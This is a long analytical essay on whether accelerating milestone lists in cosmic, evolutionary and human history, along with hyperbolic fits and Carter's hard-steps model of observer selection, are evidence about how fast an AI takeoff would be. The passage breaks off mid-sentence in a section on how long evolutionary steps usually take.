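# What cosmic and evolutionary acceleration can tell us about AI takeoff

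## What are acceleration narratives, and what could a forecaster want from them?

An acceleration narrative is the claim that the most important events in the history of the universe, life and humanity have come at ever shorter intervals, and that a forecaster can learn something from this. Some proponents, most prominently the inventor Ray Kurzweil, infer that intelligent machines will bring the next and fastest change in the series.

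The evidence usually takes the form of a milestone list, a dated sequence of the events its compiler judges most important. The physicist Theodore Modis drew up the best-known one in 2002 and reprinted it in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). He worked from thirteen sources, ranging from the Encyclopaedia Britannica to a private communication from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and merged related events into 28 "canonical" milestones. Eight of them show what the list is like.

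| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bang | 15.5 billion | 11.5 billion years |
| Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 1.9 billion years |
| First eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 2.1 billion | 1.7 billion years |
| Cambrian explosion of animal forms | 430 million | 400 million years |
| First hominids | 28.5 million | 28.5 million years |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 10,800 years |
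| Industrial revolution | 223 | 218 years |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – |

Some of these dates look odd. Cosmologists now put the Big Bang at 13.8 billion years ago. The Cambrian date is too recent because Modis averaged the dates in each cluster, and this cluster also contains the first trees and reptiles. For agriculture, Modis's own table has 19,200 years, which Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, identified as a misprint for 11,000. These problems don't change the pattern. The full list has 27 gaps, and every gap except the second is shorter than the one before it. The last gap is the 45 years between a cluster around 1950 (the transistor, nuclear energy, the structure of DNA) and the internet.

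### Who tells the story

The most familiar picture of this story comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1977 book *The Dragons of Eden*, which compresses the age of the universe into one calendar year. At the current estimate of that age, one second covers about 440 years. The Solar System forms in September, and the industrial revolution begins half a second before midnight on 31 December. Sagan's calendar is a teaching device, but Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, counts it among the accounts of acceleration because the milestones it names on the way to *Homo sapiens* come at shorter and shorter intervals.

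*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) presents this acceleration as a law and proposes a mechanism for it. An evolutionary process uses the methods of one stage to build the next, so each stage takes less time. The first cells took billions of years, the new body plans of the Cambrian tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. By the year 1000, a major change of technique took a century or two. According to Kurzweil, when one technique exhausts its potential, another replaces it and the acceleration continues. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he puts the first cells and the World Wide Web on one graph. Anyone can pick events to fit such a graph. In response to this objection, *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, plots fifteen lists of key events by different compilers together. They show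 the same trend, with some scatter.

A third group of tellers comes from big history, a field that treats the cosmos, life and human society as one continuous story. The Moscow physicist Alexander Panov listed 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life through the oxygen crisis, the rise of the mammals and the first cities to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Each phase lasts, on average, a little over a third as long as the one before. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) used this pattern for a purpose unrelated to forecasting machines, which was to estimate how long the chemistry that preceded life took. Because earlier phases are longer, that chemistry should have taken even longer than the first phase of life, and Panov arrived at five to seven billion years, which is more time than the Earth has existed.

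Korotayev, a big historian, compared the lists of Modis and Panov. The two men had worked independently and from different sources, and the origin of life is the only event to which both lists give the same name and date. Yet Korotayev found that almost the same simple curve fits both lists. This persuaded him to take them seriously, despite many complaints about how Modis and Panov had chosen and dated the events.

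Someone can accept the pattern without expecting runaway change. Modis and Korotayev both expect the pace of change to fall from about now on, while Kurzweil, using Modis's 28 milestones, expects "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

### Kinds of growth

Part of that disagreement is about the shape of a curve, and the terms for such shapes are easy to confuse. Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. An economy growing 3% a year has a doubling time of about 23 years.

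In exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake where the lily pads double every few days. When they cover just under 1% of the water, the owner sees no danger and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later (a 128-fold increase), they cover the whole lake. The growth looks sudden to the owner, although its percentage rate never changed.

Hyperbolic growth is faster than this, because the growth rate itself rises with size and each doubling takes less time than the last. Korotayev's curve for the milestone lists is an example. Let *y* be the number of milestones per year and *x* the number of years left before some fixed date. The curve is then

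*y* = *k* / *x*

with *k* close to 2. When 2,000 years remain, milestones come once in a thousand years. When 200 remain, they come once a century, and when 20 remain, once a decade. The first doubling of the rate, starting from 2,000 years out, takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, the next 250, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Another way to put it is that the acceleration grows with the square of the rate (d*y*/d*t* = *y*²/*k*): at twice the pace of change, the pace is rising four times as fast.

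The singularity date is the date at which *x* reaches zero and the formula gives infinity. It is a property of the fitted curve and doesn't imply that anything real becomes infinite then. Exponential curves have no such date, so the choice between the two curves matters considerably to a forecaster. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil calls the milestone series exponential throughout, although the hyperbola fits it far better and Kurzweil prints a graph of exactly that function a few pages after the milestone charts.

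A growth mode is a long period in which some quantity doubles at a roughly fixed interval, ended by a switch to much faster doubling. For example, a population passes from one mode to another if it doubles every 1,000 years for ten thousand years and then, within a few generations, starts doubling every 50 years. The economist Robin Hanson describes economic history this way. Over a very long period, a handful of modes can look much like one smooth hyperbola, but the two lead to different expectations. On a hyperbola, growth keeps accelerating, whereas within a mode it is steady until the next switch, with no obvious sign of when that will come.

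### Accelerating change is not an intelligence explosion

Much of the argument about AI concerns a narrower process than history at large. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

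In a 2007 Machine Intelligence Research Institute blog post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky insisted on distinguishing accelerating change from the intelligence explosion. In the modest version of accelerating change, technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the modest version of the intelligence explosion, minds are the source of technology, so a technology that improves minds creates a feedback loop. These two claims are compatible, but the ambitious versions conflict. Advocates of smooth acceleration extend today's curves to predict when each technology will arrive, even after AI surpasses people. If Yudkowsky is right about the explosion, however, progress after that point runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and the old curves no longer hold.

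The two claims also need different evidence. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, divides the explosion into three feedback loops, in which AI may improve AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory, and Forethought's researchers expect AI to automate it first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether the feedback would be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement to require more research than the last. Answering that question requires measurements of AI research, and the interval between the first mammals and the first flowers has no direct bearing on it.

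An AI takeoff doesn't depend on an accelerating history either. Machines could improve machines explosively even if earlier history had moved at an even pace, and AI research could stall even after four billion years of acceleration. To use the history as evidence about AI, a forecaster has to argue that the same mechanism drives both. Kurzweil argues this by claiming that every evolutionary process builds on its own products, and his version of the narrative depends heavily on that claim.

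### What a takeoff forecast has to answer

AI takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or when its effects on the world become transformative. A forecaster has to answer four questions about takeoff, and a good answer to one may not help with the others.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether human-level AI would transform society are philosophical disagreements more about the history and future of technological change than about the machines. If so, the long historical record bears on these disputes even when nobody mentions it. What that record shows depends on which events one counts. Modis counts 28 breaks in the history of the universe. Hanson, in *Fund UberTool?*, considers sets of tools that help improve one another, and finds that at most three such "storms" in human history changed the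 growth rate of the world economy substantially and for long. Three cases give a forecaster much less evidence than 28, though the three may resemble an AI takeoff more closely.

A forecaster will also want to know when the next transition will come. A fitted curve seems most useful here, because one can extend it and read off a date, as several people have done with their own milestone lists. But predicting a date requires more from the record than showing that change tends to speed up. Someone could accept that tendency and still have no idea whether the next transition is ten years away or three hundred.

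A forecaster may also want to know how much faster the world will change once the transition has begun. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That figure credits each decade with the rate reached at its end (20 years' worth, then 40, then 80, up to 10,240). If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* envisages a century of technological progress within a few years. Economists tend to focus on gross world product, the total value of goods and services that the world produces in a year. Growth above 30% a year is called explosive growth, and at 30% the world economy would double in a little over two and a half years.

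The remaining question is how abrupt and how local the change would be. It could begin in one project that pulls away from everyone else within weeks, or spread through the whole economy over decades. *What are the differences between a singularity …*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the best-known disagreement, between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Both expect very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky argues for a sudden jump from AI that improves itself in one place, and Hanson for a more gradual and widely shared process. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff. According to Eden, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts both cosmic acceleration and the coming of superintelligence, but denies that this step would be any more of a break than earlier ones. A list of milestones is weak evidence on this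 question because it gives each change a single date, without recording how long the change took or how many places shared in it.

### Three possible verdicts

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an acceleration narrative supports an answer to any of these questions. It is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a forecaster gives a faster transition a one in five chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is twice as probable if the transition is coming as if it is not has a ratio of 2, so it moves the odds to 2 to 4, or a one in three chance. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks impressive on a chart. To use a milestone list as evidence, the forecaster therefore needs to estimate how probable such a list would be if AI were about to bring a faster transition, and how probable it would be if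 AI were not.

A forecaster might conclude that the ratio is somewhat above 1. The pattern then gives a weak prior, meaning a modest tilt towards faster transitions before the forecaster has looked at AI itself. Others may call it a motivating story, with no measurable force as evidence but some use in getting people to consider that the pace of change in their own lifetimes is not fixed. The harshest verdict is that the pattern is worthless and should be left out of a forecast, because people looking back at any time would have drawn up much the same list whatever the future held.

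## How much of the acceleration survives criticism of the lists and plots?

The harshest of those verdicts rests on two criticisms of the milestone lists. Compilers choose which events to include, and they know far more about the recent past than the distant past. They then plot the events by how long ago they happened, which turns almost any such list into a straight line.

### How compilers choose events

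Compilers have more events to choose from in recent periods because more evidence survives. Few rocks remain from the Earth's first billion years, soft-bodied animals rarely leave fossils, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. Memory may add to this bias. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who noticed that notable events seem to converge on the twenty-first century, warned that differences in how people remember recent and distant events could create an illusion of acceleration.

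Compilers also divide recent time more finely. Modis puts the first mammals, birds and dinosaurs into one milestone, 210 million years ago. The American Museum of Natural History, one of his sources, dates the first dinosaurs 90 million years before the first known birds. Yet Modis gives the car and the aeroplane one milestone and the transistor another, 50 years later. A proponent could reply that no 50 years of the Jurassic contained anything as important as the transistor. That may be true, but the proponent would be judging importance by what matters to people or led to their existence.

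The biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart on these grounds. The biological part of the chart runs from reptiles to mammals, primates, apes and hominids, then to the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. From the mammals on, each group is a branch of the one before, so each has to be younger. Myers pointed out that the ancestors of cows passed through similar divisions. A chart for cows could run from mammals through hoofed mammals and the cattle family to the genus *Bos*. Its milestones would arrive about as fast as those on the human chart for billions of years, but they wouldn't lead to computers.

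The more probable a list with shrinking gaps would be without real acceleration, the lower the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster gives real acceleration a 20% chance. She thinks such a list is 95% likely if history accelerated and still 80% likely if it did not, because compilers favour recent events. The ratio is then about 1.19, which raises her probability of real acceleration from 20% to 23%. (These figures are illustrative and ignore any bias from the fact that only some histories produce observers.) The effect on a forecast about AI is even smaller, because past acceleration is relevant to AI only if the same causes are at work.

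### Do fifteen lists count as fifteen pieces of evidence?

Kurzweil (2005) replies in *The Singularity Is Near* that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". His evidence is a chart of fifteen lists, including Sagan's calendar and lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History.

This would be a powerful reply if the lists' errors were independent. Fifteen ratios of 1.19 would then multiply to about 13, which would raise a one in five chance to better than three in four. But if every compiler divides the recent past more finely, all fifteen lists will show acceleration even in a history that had none, and together they provide little more evidence than a single list.

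The lists are also related to one another. Two of the fifteen are Modis's own, and at least ten of the others are sources he used to derive his canonical milestones. Those milestones, which Kurzweil prints on the next page as showing "the same progression", are therefore largely the same data. Some lists have a narrow subject, which adds points to the recent end of the chart. Johanson and Edgar's list contains only human ancestors and their relatives over the last 4.4 million years. It shows no acceleration by itself, as its first and last gaps are both 200,000 years.

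Sagan's list is the most revealing, because much of its acceleration probably comes from a change of unit in his calendar. Between 570 and 210 million years ago, the list has nine gaps in a row of exactly 40 million years. From 4,800 years ago to the present, it has ten gaps in a row of 400 to 500 years, so it shows no acceleration within recorded history. Sagan took the universe to be about 15 billion years old, which makes one day of his calendar 41 million years and one second about 475 years. He named roughly one event per day for late December and one per second for the last moments of New Year's Eve.

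In the Britannica list, the gaps between 420 and 66 million years ago tend to get longer, from 50 million years or less at the start to 74 million at the end. Its last entry is "Present", and the University of Arizona's list ends with "Us". An entry like that guarantees a point on the trend line, because the final gap then equals the age of the event before it.

The lists by Modis and Panov are the best case for independence because they share no sources and few events. Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to each list. The two curves have similar constants (2.054 for Modis, 1.886 for Panov) and nearly the same singularity date (2029 and 2027), and each curve accounts for about 99.9% of the variation in the rate of milestones.

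This agreement makes it unlikely that the curve comes from Modis's personal taste. But if two people name mostly different events and still get the same curve, the curve may reflect how people compile such lists more than the events themselves. Modis and Panov both looked back over billions of years from around 2000 and chose 20 to 28 events, so a bias that affects everyone who does this would affect them both.

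### A rule that always gives a straight line

Imagine an author who follows a rule that has nothing to do with history. Starting from the Big Bang, the author names one event each time the distance from the present shrinks by a factor of 2.2. If one event lies *T* years before the present, the next lies *T*/2.2 years before it, and the gap between them is

gap = *T* − *T*/2.2 ≈ 0.545 *T*

The gap is always 54.5% of the time before the present. In logarithms (base 10),

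log(gap) ≈ log(*T*) − 0.26

Kurzweil's main charts are log-log plots, on which each interval along either axis multiplies the value by ten. On such a plot, this equation is a straight line with a slope of 1. If each step divides the distance from the present by 2.2, getting from 13.8 billion years ago to 10 years ago takes log(1.38 billion)/log(2.2), or about 27 steps. Modis's list has 27 gaps between 15.5 billion years ago and 5 years ago, so the distance from the present shrinks by an average factor of 2.25 per gap.

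The rule also produces Korotayev's hyperbola. The rate of events is one divided by the gap, or 1.83/*T*, and 1.83 is close to both of his fitted constants. The hyperbola's singularity falls at *T* = 0, which is the year the author is writing.

The table applies the rule twice, once for an author writing in 2000 and once for a hypothetical author writing in 1500 with modern knowledge of earlier events.

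| Step | Years before the author's present | Gap to the next event (years) | Date, writing in 2000 | Date, writing in 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 billion | 7.5 billion | – | – |
| 10 | 5.2 million | 2.8 million | – | – |
| 15 | 101,000 | 55,000 | – | – |
| 20 | 1,956 | 1,067 | AD 44 | 457 BC |
| 22 | 404 | 220 | 1596 | 1096 |
| 25 | 38 | 21 | 1962 | 1462 |
| 27 | 8 | 4 | 1992 | 1492 |

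The author in 1500 could easily fill the slots with Periclean Athens for 457 BC, the First Crusade for 1096, the spread of printing for 1462 and Columbus's voyage for 1492. The list would converge on 1500 and look as convincing as Modis's.

Real compilers don't follow the rule exactly. In the version of the Modis list that Korotayev analysed, each gap is between a third and three quarters of the time from the event to the present, except the last, which is 90%. But this scatter hardly shows on a chart covering nine or ten powers of ten. A compiler who picked the fraction at random between 20% and 90% at every step would still get a line that accounts for more than 99% of the variation, so the 99.9% fit is much less impressive than it sounds. No point can lie above the chart's diagonal, because no gap can be longer than the time between the event and the present. Points far below the diagonal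 would require a compiler to list ancient events at short intervals, which hardly anyone does.

If the acceleration towards 2029 were real, someone compiling a list in 1500 should have found at most one milestone in the previous two centuries, because on Korotayev's curve for the Modis list milestones were then coming about 260 years apart. The rule predicts five. No such list survives from 1500, but it is hard to believe that its compiler would have chosen only one of the Black Death, the printing press, the fall of Constantinople and Columbus's voyage.

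The straight line is little evidence of acceleration (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because a compiler who spaces events in proportion to how long ago they happened will get the line whether or not change has sped up.

### Why the singularity is always near

In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's countdown chart stopped about 30 years before its publication. He extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum was otherwise sympathetic and thought Kurzweil was right about intelligent machines.

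Kurzweil answered by email that extending a log-log plot isn't valid. An axis that gives the logarithm of years before the present can't show future dates. To project the trend, he said, one should put time on a linear axis and then check that the process won't run into limits. The log-log chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly drew a more general conclusion in 2006, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kelly argued that if someone had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. By his argument, the same would have happened when the first cities appeared or when radio was new, and it will happen again in 3006.

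Kelly combines two arguments here, one more damaging than the other. One is that an exponential curve on ordinary axes looks almost vertical at its right-hand end wherever the chart stops, so the steep part is always "now". This is true, but the growth can still be real. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agrees that an exponential looks the same everywhere and points to the early internet. Its growth from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 mattered only to a few thousand scientists, but the same eightfold growth ten years later, from 10 million to 80 million, had far larger effects, as with the last doublings of his lily pads.

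Kelly's other argument concerns measuring time backwards from the present on a logarithmic axis, and Kurzweil has no good answer to it. He calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and repeats that the graphs are only meant to show past acceleration. He therefore can't claim to read a date off the chart, and he does base his forecasts on trends in computing instead. But the rule in the previous example would produce the same chart even if history had not accelerated, so the chart is poor evidence even for acceleration.

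### A mechanism for the curve

Even if compilers' habits are enough to produce the curve, a real process might follow it too. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, propose such a process, based on the idea that new things arise by combining existing ones. Three elements allow seven combinations (three single elements, three pairs and one triple), and ten allow 1,023. Larger combinations are harder to achieve, so the model gives a combination of *i* elements the weight α^*i*, where α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up all the combinations gives, approximately,

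d*M*/d*t* = ν(1 + α)^*M*

Here *M* is the number of milestones so far and ν sets the time scale. Every new milestone multiplies the pace of change by 1 + α. If ρ is that pace, it follows that

dρ/d*t* = βρ², with β = ln(1 + α)

which is the equation of a hyperbola. The paper gives the rates as 2.054/(2029 − *t*) for the Modis list and 1.886/(2027 − *t*) for the Panov list, where *t* is the calendar year. These are the same curves that Korotayev had fitted.

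The model shows that recombination could generate a hyperbola, but not that it generated this one. Bellina and colleagues include every possible combination because they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, and nobody has counted the elements that combined to make the Cambrian explosion. They estimated β by fitting a straight line to the gaps plotted against the time before the present, which gave a slope of 0.513 for Modis and 0.608 for Panov. The invented list above has a slope of 0.545, so it would pass the same test.

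Their fit also moved the singularity dates. The Modis list now gives 2058, give or take 18 years, and the Panov list gives 2016, give or take 3. Korotayev had been struck that the two dates were only two years apart, and they are now 42 years apart. Panov had calculated 2004 from his own list. Bellina and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results to fitting technique, and say that the date depends strongly on where the data end. This is because moving the date by 30 years changes the distance to the fall of Rome by about 2% and the distance to the Cambrian by practically nothing, so only the last few milestones can help determine the date.

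They are equally sceptical about the singularity, and trace it to a mathematical shortcut. Milestones come one at a time, but the equation above treats *M* as growing continuously. In the original model, time moves in fixed steps and each step adds a finite number of elements, so *M* can become enormous but can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the steps shrink to zero.

To illustrate this, Bellina and colleagues advance the Modis list one event at a time. They get a next milestone in about 2045 and another in about 2065, after the supposed singularity of 2058. This example is less convincing than the general argument. Each gap is about a third shorter than the last (45 years, then 30, then 20), so the gaps still add up to a finite total, and infinitely many milestones would arrive by shortly after 2100. The infinity disappears only when the clock moves in fixed steps. Either way,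 the date depends on how one chooses to calculate it.

The paper warns against using the fitted values for long-term prediction, because the continuous and discrete versions diverge further as the singularity approaches. The warning also applies to predicting the slowdown that Modis and Korotayev expect. The model includes no resource limits or other causes of a slowdown, so its singularity date can't be used to predict when growth will slow.

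Even measured data give unstable dates. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and got a singularity in November 2026. Bellina and colleagues repeat a calculation from that work showing that the predicted date depends on when the observer makes the prediction. With population figures up to 800, Charlemagne would have expected the singularity in 300 years, and Napoleon, a thousand years later, would have expected it in 30. Extended backwards, the 1960 curve reaches a population of one nearly 200 billion years ago, long before the Big Bang.

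### What remains of the acceleration

Population is still much better evidence than a milestone list, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which events are important. On von Foerster's curve, world population took about 500 years to double from its level in 1000 and about 60 years to double from its level in 1900. Estimates for early centuries are rough, but the errors would have to be very large to account for a change of that size. World economic output also grew much faster in recent centuries than before, and neither trend depends on using a logarithmic axis that ends at the present.

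Korotayev tries to extend this support to the milestones. He cites Alexey Fomin's calculations that population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the intervals between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. Korotayev concludes that milestones and population are two aspects of one process. But on a hyperbola, population is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. Any list of events whose distances to the singularity shrink by a factor of 2.67 at each step will therefore show population rising by the same factor, even if the events were picked arbitrarily. Bellina and colleagues reject the comparison for a different reason: total population follows a hyperbola, whereas in the milestone lists only the rate does, and the two need different models.

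Counting inventions instead of choosing them produces a curve with a different shape. The number of US patents grew rapidly until about 1860 and then roughly exponentially, at a steady percentage rate, which gives no singularity date. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, since one may cover a jet engine and another a bottle opener. But they do suggest that technology can advance for more than a century without following the hyperbola expected from the milestone lists.

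The population and output figures are some evidence that the pace of change isn't fixed, so the likelihood ratio for that broad claim stays above 1. The ratio is close to 1 for the smooth curve through cosmic history and the date at its end. A ratio close to 1 isn't evidence against a sudden transition either. A reader of a recent republication of Kelly's essay objected that a real change in how the world is organised need not show up as a special point on any growth curve. Kelly agreed, and wrote that such a transition could come "any day now".

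## Does our existence as observers distort the record?

Even a complete and perfectly dated list of milestones would be biased, because observers can only look back on histories that produced observers. The list always describes a history in which life began, cells became complex and intelligent animals evolved, and it leaves out planets where one of these steps failed. This bias is called an observer selection effect.

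Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, show how strong the effect can be by comparing two hypotheses, that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life and that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its own ancestors, so its members can't use that finding to tell which hypothesis is true.

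For the most part, the same effect doesn't explain the shrinking gaps in the milestone lists. The reason comes from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983.

### Carter's hard steps

Carter began with the coincidence that humans appeared when the Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, about half the 10 billion years for which the Sun burns hydrogen. Evolution and the burning of stars are unrelated, so these two times could easily have differed by many powers of ten. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to live on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match between the two timescales would be a fluke. Carter preferred a third possibility, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Most stars would then burn out before intelligence evolved on their planets, and in the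 few cases where it did evolve, it would tend to appear late in the star's life.

Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through several hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) compares this to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Suppose step *i* has a constant chance λ*ᵢ* per year of happening once the step before it is complete. The probability density for a history with steps at times *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *tₙ* is

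λ₁e^(−λ₁*t*₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂(*t*₂−*t*₁)) × …

If every step is hard, each λ*ᵢ* multiplied by the available time *T* is much smaller than 1. The exponential factors are then all close to 1, which leaves

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ*ₙ*

This doesn't contain the dates, so every set of dates within the window is about equally likely. A successful history looks like *n* dates picked at random and put in order. They cut the window into *n* + 1 pieces, and the average length of each piece is

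*T* / (*n* + 1)

The difficulty of the steps affects how many planets succeed, but has almost no effect on when the steps happen on those that do. If five steps would each take 100 billion years on average, and the window is 5.5 billion years, roughly one planet in 250 million completes all five. If one of the steps were a thousand times harder, only one planet in 250 billion would succeed, but the average spacing on successful planets would still be about 0.92 billion years (5.5/6).

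Hanson worked out in 1998 that this holds for steps of unequal difficulty, and he explained it with locks. In his example, people each have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the people who open all five. One of them took 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks are recognisable, but nobody could tell from the other three times which lock takes 100 hours on average.

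The table applies the result to a window from 4.5 billion years ago to a billion years from now, when the brightening Sun is expected to make the Earth too hot for complex life. The five candidate steps are the most popular of those surveyed in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024).

| Candidate step | Average date in the model (billion years ago) | Estimated date (billion years ago) |
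|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.6 | 4.1 to 3.5 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 2.7 | 2.4 or earlier |
| Eukaryotes | 1.8 | 1.9 to 1.6 |
| Multicellular animals | 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.1 in the future | 0.0002 |

The match is close, perhaps suspiciously so. Random dates scatter widely, with a standard deviation of 0.77 billion years for gaps that average 0.92 billion. According to Mills and colleagues, the gaps between the candidates average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. Four random gaps would differ by less than a factor of three only about one time in ten. One likely reason is that people choose candidates partly for their even spacing. Carter, for instance, noticed that two of the Earth's four geological eons lasted about twice as long as the other two, and assigned two hard steps to each of the long ones.

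The model has better support outside the history of life. Biologists have used it since 1953 to explain cancer, as Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. A tumour typically needs six or seven mutations in one cell, and each would take much longer than a lifetime to appear in any given cell. But a human body has some 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. The timing of cancer follows the power law the model predicts, in which the chance of completing *n* steps within time *T* grows as *T*^*n*.

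### Selection makes the gaps even

Selecting for success makes the gaps between hard steps equal on average, so it doesn't by itself make later gaps shorter. If all 26 of Modis's milestones from the origin of life onwards were hard steps, they would be about 200 million years apart on average. But more than half fall within the last six million years. In the five-step example, the chance that any particular gap is shorter than six million years is about one in 180.

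Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that there was probably at most one hard step after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They write that observation selection could not have given us "hundreds or thousands of steps of acceleration".

Short gaps can still come from easy steps, like the first two locks. A few hard steps followed by many easy ones would produce long gaps and then a rush of events, but the rush would be real. Selection could even hide an acceleration. If successive steps needed 10 trillion, 1 trillion and 100 billion years on average, the survivors would see roughly equal gaps, even though each step was ten times easier than the last.

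The even spacing holds under fairly general conditions. In *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to branching histories, where several routes compete at each stage. If the chance of every step rises over the life of the planet, for example because there are more species in which a step could occur, the steps bunch towards the end of the window instead. In that case, the underlying pace really has increased.

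Catastrophes are a more awkward exception, because they allow selection itself to shorten the gaps. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model to disasters that undo a step. If an asteroid can wipe out the only lineage with complex cells, a planet is more likely to produce observers when the remaining steps happen before the next asteroid hits. Those observers will find that the last steps in their history came quickly. But this effect could produce the gaps in a milestone list, which shrink from billions of years to decades, only if each new step were far easier to lose than the one before. Shulman and Bostrom also expect the effect to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, since a longer history gives each step more chances to happen.

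### Looking only at our own ancestors

A different bias comes from listing only events on the line that led to us. Modis accepts this limitation in his list. He calls the universe it describes "anthropic" and argues that the human point of view is the only one that counts.

Counting this way leaves out many innovations from the distant past. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 separate times, and multicellular life arose more than 40 times, but a list that follows human ancestry can include each only once. The recent, cultural part of the list omits much less, because every human invention belongs to our species. This can make change appear to speed up even if innovations arose at a steady rate across all of life. A fairer count would include innovations in every lineage.

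Innovations outside our own lineage are also better evidence of how easily evolution produces a trait. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose it is equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Observers can exist without echolocation, so finding it on Earth makes the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis. Finding that our own ancestors evolved nervous systems doesn't justify a similar update.

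Intelligence has partly passed this test. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and resembled a tiny worm, but octopuses still evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, which separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and elephants, which separated about 100 million years ago, also developed impressive abilities.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, goes too far in describing these cases as unbiased evidence. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems like theirs may have been extraordinarily hard to evolve. Their brains may also work in ways that evolution couldn't scale up to human level. The cases are still evidence against a major obstacle between the first nervous systems and the mind of a crow.

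### Being born when there are many people

More people are alive to look at the record when populations are large. Suppose someone reasons as if they were a random member of everyone who has ever lived (philosophers call a general version of this rule the self-sampling assumption). In a population that doubles at regular intervals, about half of all births up to any date fall within the last doubling time. A random person is therefore likely to live near the top of the population curve and to find the largest absolute increases in the recent past.

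This can make growth look more typical than it is. Imagine a population that alternates forever between 100 million people in one century and 200 million in the next. It has no long-term growth, but if lifespans stay the same, two thirds of all people live in the crowded centuries and look back on a doubling, while one third look back on a halving.

But the bias affects when an observer is likely to live, and doesn't change how fast growth was before then. World population doubled far more slowly after 1000 than after 1900, and a historian born in any later century would find the same. So although population weighting gives us a reason to expect fast growth in our own time, it gives us no reason to doubt that growth was slower in the Middle Ages.

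### How long would the steps usually take?

Observer selection doesn't explain most of the acceleration, but it does make Earth's record an unreliable guide to how long each step usually takes. A step that took a billion years here might take a very different amount of time on a typical planet.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues measured how much uncertainty this leaves. They considered the origins of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and intelligence, in various combinations. For each step, they began with a prior on the average waiting time that ranged from the time a bacterium takes to divide to 10^10 billion years and treated every order of magnitude as equally plausible. They then updated on the dates of the steps, correcting for the fact that we could only observe a history in which every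 step happened within the Earth's lifetime.

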